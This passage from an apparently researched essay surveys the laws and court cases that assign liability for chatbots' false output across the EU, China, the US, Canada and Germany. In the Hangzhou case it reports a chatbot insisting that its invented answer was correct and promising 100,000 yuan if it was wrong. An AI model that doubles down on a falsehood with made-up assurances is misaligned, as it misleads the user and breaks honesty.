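This is a strong argument for teaching the public, but developers are still responsible because they decide how readily the chatbot abstains and whether it links to sources. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats education as one remedy among several. It also suggests giving users simple reports on how a model is likely to perform, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most of them.

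Suppose a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and its users catch 30% of them, so seven go undetected. A course that raised the detection rate to 40% would reduce the undetected errors to six. Halving the chatbot's errors would reduce them to 3.5, if users stayed as careful, and would also protect people who never took the course. The argument for relying on users is even weaker in a hospital, where a pharmacist or a dose-checking program can review the answer before it reaches a patient.

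## Legal duties of accuracy and liability for false output

Warnings and lessons leave users to catch a chatbot's errors. Legislators and courts can shift some of that work to the companies that build and run chatbots, either by setting accuracy standards in advance or by imposing liability when a false answer does harm. Most rules and rulings so far apply to inaccuracy in general, whether the model invented a fact or copied a mistake.

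### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The postponed start date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

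Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about their health. The high-risk list includes a research tool that helps judges interpret the law but not the same tool sold to a law firm, even though most of the fake citations that reach courts come from lawyers and people representing themselves.

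If the only accuracy metric declared were the share of correct answers, the law would reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues found that benchmarks do.

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have separate duties. Since 2 August 2025 they have had to document a new model's capabilities and limitations and pass that information to companies that build on the model. None of these duties sets a required level of accuracy. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

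Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The voluntary code of practice on this duty lists a tendency to hallucinate as one trait that can contribute to them. The harm from one wrong answer about a drug dose would be far too small in scale to count as a systemic risk.

### China's Interim Measures

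China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to ordinary public chatbots. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final Article 4 instead requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, so a provider can comply even if its chatbot still gives false answers.

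The Measures also forbid using generative AI to produce false information. Zhang Suhua and Li Kai (2024), law scholars at Wuhan University, object that the Measures do not specify who supervises this ban, what the supervisors must do or who is liable when someone breaks it. Courts have since had to answer these questions partly themselves.

### NIST's suggested actions

The US standards body NIST treats hallucination as a risk of its own, but only in voluntary guidance. Its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, lists "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination in general, as one of 12 risks. NIST defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier.

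The profile suggests actions for each risk. For confabulation, it suggests that developers and deployers check the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use. It also suggests that they compare output with known correct answers and avoid judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. Checking citations might have exposed the unsupported claims that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools.

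The profile is voluntary, but a claimant in a negligence case might cite it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

### False personal data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what they use the data for. People also have a right to have false data about themselves corrected.

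If a clinic has the wrong date of birth for a patient, a clerk can correct one field in the record, and everyone who opens the file afterwards sees the right date. A language model has no such field. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai, which suggests that there may be no stored date to correct.

To correct a false statement about a person, a developer can retrain the model on better text, supply the right fact through retrieval, or filter the output. Retraining is expensive and might not remove the error. A filter keeps the false statement from reaching users but doesn't change the model's weights, and it may block true statements about the same person.

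Regulators disagree on whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, and that people's rights therefore apply only to a system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that the answer depends on the model.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the accuracy principle in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by filtering out all information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in September 2024, which told TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the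 case.

That month noyb filed the second complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The story gave his home town and number of children correctly. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

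The GDPR applies the same test to both errors, though they differ in kind. A wrong birthday might come from a bad web page, while the murders were plainly invented. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data protection authority recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to meet the accuracy principle. Of these, only confidence thresholds specifically target answers without a basis. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a company that a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud must rely on other law.

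### Disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Defamation is the legal claim most often considered for false AI output. In the best-known American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights and gave it a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters.

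Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, where a private person has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, it had told Riehl that it could not read the link, and Riehl soon established that the story was untrue and never published it.
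- Walters had not shown fault under either standard. The judge rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, since that would amount to liability without fault.
- Walters had suffered no loss and had not asked for a correction before suing.

The disclaimers helped OpenAI only as part of the evidence about how one reader, a journalist who knew the subject, understood the answer. The developer would have a much harder case to defend if a customer believed an answer with similar warnings and cancelled a contract because of it. Warned readers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues still missed most of the subtle fabrications, so a court would be unwise to assume that a warning keeps people from believing what they read.

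### An airline's chatbot

Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's false answer even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to the actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

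Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required a false statement, a lack of reasonable care and reasonable reliance on the statement. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

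Li and colleagues list the case as an early example of hallucination, but it may not have been one. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. A person could have written the wrong answer into a script. The tribunal did not need to know how the answer was produced, because the airline would have been just as careless either way.

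### The Hangzhou ruling

The first Chinese ruling on hallucination reached the opposite result. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a college, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it replied that the information was correct and that it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in details from the college's website, the chatbot's reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

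The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable* (CTILS, 2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise. It also found that the company had not used the chatbot to make an offer and that Liang could not reasonably treat such a random promise as the company's own.

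The court then considered whether the company was liable without fault, as the maker of a faulty product might be. It held that a chatbot is a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang (2026), gives four reasons. A chatbot has no single use against which to check its quality, its output is not usually highly dangerous, its provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and liability without fault might hold back the industry.

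To decide whether the company was at fault, the court divided its duty of care into three parts:

- Illegal or harmful content: the provider must review it strictly.
- Limits of the service: the provider must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an extra warning at the right moment when a question concerns someone's safety or property.
- Accuracy: the provider must use the technical measures that are common in the industry, such as retrieval. It does not have to guarantee that each answer is right.

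The court found no fault because the company used retrieval and had shown warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. Liang also had no evidence that he had lost anything or that the answer had affected his application. CTILS notes that the court would expect more of services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship.

This standard for accuracy depends on the industry norm, so if all developers train their models in ways that reward guessing, a developer can meet it with a model that guesses as much as its competitors' models do. The ruling gives companies a reason to adopt retrieval once others have done so, but little reason to be the first to introduce a better way for models to abstain from answering.

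In the EU, by contrast, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not have covered Liang's wasted time or the damage to Walters's reputation. Its preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a drug, courts will have to decide whether that is a defect in the software or just bad information.

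### An invented prison sentence

Chinese law protects people more strongly against damage to their reputation than against a missed application. In September 2024 the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang searched for his own name on Baidu, China's main search engine. Its AI answer stated that he had received a three-year prison sentence and showed a photo of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent a legal letter and complained repeatedly, but the claim never fully disappeared, according to 法治网 (2026), the website of China's *Legal Daily*.

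Baidu argued that nobody can foresee a hallucination and that a provider of neutral technology should not be liable for one. The courts found Baidu at fault, and the ruling became final on appeal in 2026. They ordered a written apology but rejected Li's claims for money, including 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to fix the problem. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the result as accountability without strict liability.

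The two Chinese rulings can be reconciled because they involved different harms. Liang claimed a purely financial loss that he could not prove, while Li suffered an attack on his reputation from a claim about a named person's criminal record, which is the kind of claim a provider can anticipate and check. Experts cited by 法治网 would require an authoritative database or several independent sources before an AI answer links anyone to a crime. They would also judge providers against the best feasible technology, a stricter test than the common industry measures used in the Hangzhou ruling.

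In September Li said he had received the apology. NetEase (2026) reported that Baidu's AI also seemed to be blocking his name. If so, Baidu's remedy was similar to the one OpenAI proposed in the Austrian case, which was to block a person's name instead of correcting the false information. This may be a poor remedy for a lawyer who wants clients to find him.

Users can be liable too. The Beijing Internet Court (2026) ruled on a video about the death of a live-streamer, whose agency had supposedly pressed them to keep working while ill. The person who posted it had asked an AI system to write the script and add material from online reports. The court held that anyone who publishes AI-generated text has a duty to check it. It ordered an apology and some compensation for the agency, which had asked for 30,000 yuan.

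### China's notice rule

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued 24 guidelines for Chinese courts on AI disputes. Liability still depends on fault by default. Judges should consider how and where people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, and what its developer or provider did, or could have done, to prevent harm.

The guidelines add a rule for generated content that damages someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights. A provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to act in time, for example by stopping the output. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity. Zhou Jiahai, a senior official of the court, told CCTV News (2026) that providers cannot predict every prompt or screen so much output in advance, but can act once they know of a problem.

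The court borrowed this idea from the rules for websites that host other people's posts. Those rules have an exception for violations too obvious to miss. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an article in the *People's Court Daily*, reports that courts may apply this exception to AI companies that ignore an obvious risk, even if the companies have received no notice.

Li's complaint would fit the notice rule well, since the same false claim kept appearing in public search results and he could report it. The rule does little about a fabricated claim that appears once in a private chat, because the person it concerns may never hear of it. It also does not cover errors such as a wrong dose or a nonexistent campus, where the victim is the user and learns of the error only after relying on it. Ordinary fault-based liability applies to those cases instead.

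The court's introduction to the guidelines mentions "AI hallucination", but the rule refers only to automatically generated content. A provider must therefore act on a copied falsehood as well as an invented one.

### Google and the Munich publishers

A German court has been stricter, holding Google liable for incorrect AI answers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for two Munich publishers, and how its AI Overview then wrongly linked them to scams. The publishers formally demanded that Google stop, but according to ASIS International's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), Google did not correct the text.

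The Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for the claims and issued a temporary injunction. A search engine usually has some protection when it only lists other people's pages, but here the false connection appeared in Google's own summary. German law allows an injunction without proof of fault, so the publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, as they would to get damages. The ruling is preliminary, and a post on Google's developer forum links to a June Reuters report on Google's appeal.

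### American suits over real losses

No American court has yet decided a case with the evidence that Walters lacked. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in Minnesota in March 2025 after an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales. Wolf River claims that customers left after seeing this, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026). If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will have to prove negligence but not that Google knew the statement was false. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled within four months, so the case produced no ruling on fault.

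Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The allegation closest to hallucination is that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. Most of the others concern delusions, suicide and violence. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections". These suits focus on what the company told the public about its product, so a state might succeed without showing what caused any particular false answer.

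The table compares the cases that courts or tribunals have decided, including the preliminary ruling in Munich.

| Case | Claim | Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | Negligent misrepresentation of a refund policy | Yes, a lack of reasonable care | 812.02 Canadian dollars |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, 2025 | Defamation, invented embezzlement | Yes, at least negligence | OpenAI won |
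| Hangzhou, 2025 | Misleading information about a college | Yes, a breach of the duty of care | Claim dismissed |
| Nanjing, 2026 | Defamation, invented prison sentence | Yes | Written apology, no damages |
| Beijing, 2026 | Defamation by a user who published AI text | Yes, a failure to check | Apology and some damages |
| Munich, 2026 | False links to scams | No, for an injunction | Temporary injunction |

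The two awards of money were against an airline and the owner of a video account, both of which had passed the output on to others. No court in the table ordered a model's developer to pay damages. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with how fault is proved. A claimant can easily show that an airline should have known its own refund policy, but would find it much harder to show what a developer should have done differently about one answer among billions.

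### Would a law on hallucination do better?

Critics disagree about what the existing rules lack. Li and colleagues think regulators focus too much on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate system makes people less watchful, much as Cao Yongping warned. They also argue that an accurate answer can still manipulate its reader, and that the range of views in society may narrow if millions of people get the same well-scored answer. In their view, the EU relies too heavily on accuracy, while the patchwork of American rules is more flexible but offers no coherent protection.

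An accuracy rule such as Article 15 cannot address misplaced trust, because the system would pass the test. If a chatbot narrows the range of views by giving everyone the same true, well-supported answer, that may be bad for debate, but it is hard to see why a rule on hallucination should cover it. Li and colleagues can include it because their definition of hallucination covers oversimplified, flattering and biased output as well as fabrication. They do not oppose better accuracy, but they also want developers to add statements of uncertainty and a wider range of sources, and more than one body to oversee the results.

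Linyi Xu argues instead that general AI rules are not specific enough. Her thesis divides a model's life into five stages, from design to monitoring, and compares how the EU and China handle hallucination at each. She finds that the EU's rules cover all five, while China's concentrate on design, monitoring and later updates. China's narrower measures are easier to put into practice. She thinks both need a response made for hallucination, which neither yet has. Xu submitted the thesis before the Supreme People's Court issued its guidelines, which come a little closer to a targeted response but still apply to false content of any origin.

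The opposite view is that existing law is adequate. Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an, praises the Chinese guidelines for adapting ordinary civil law to AI instead of building a separate system. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) predicts that courts will keep adapting traditional defamation law. *Moffatt* supports this view, since the tribunal did not need a theory of AI to decide that an airline is responsible for the information on its own website.

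A special law would also need to define hallucination, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. If the law applied only to answers without a basis, a developer could argue in its defense that the model had copied the falsehood from somewhere. The claimant would then have to search training data that only the developer holds. The general approach is therefore better for compensating victims.

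Liability is less convincing as a way to prevent hallucinations. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people a false deadline that costs each of them $500. Few would sue over that sum, and some would never learn why they missed the deadline. If ten sue and win, the developer pays $5,000 for $500,000 of harm, so it has little financial reason to make the model more cautious.

Regulators could require developers to test their models on questions the models should not be able to answer, and to publish the shares of wrong answers and abstentions separately. Because this rule would aim at prevention, it would not require classifying each false answer. Article 15 allows for such tests in high-risk systems, since it does not prescribe a single metric, but covering ordinary chatbots would require a new rule.
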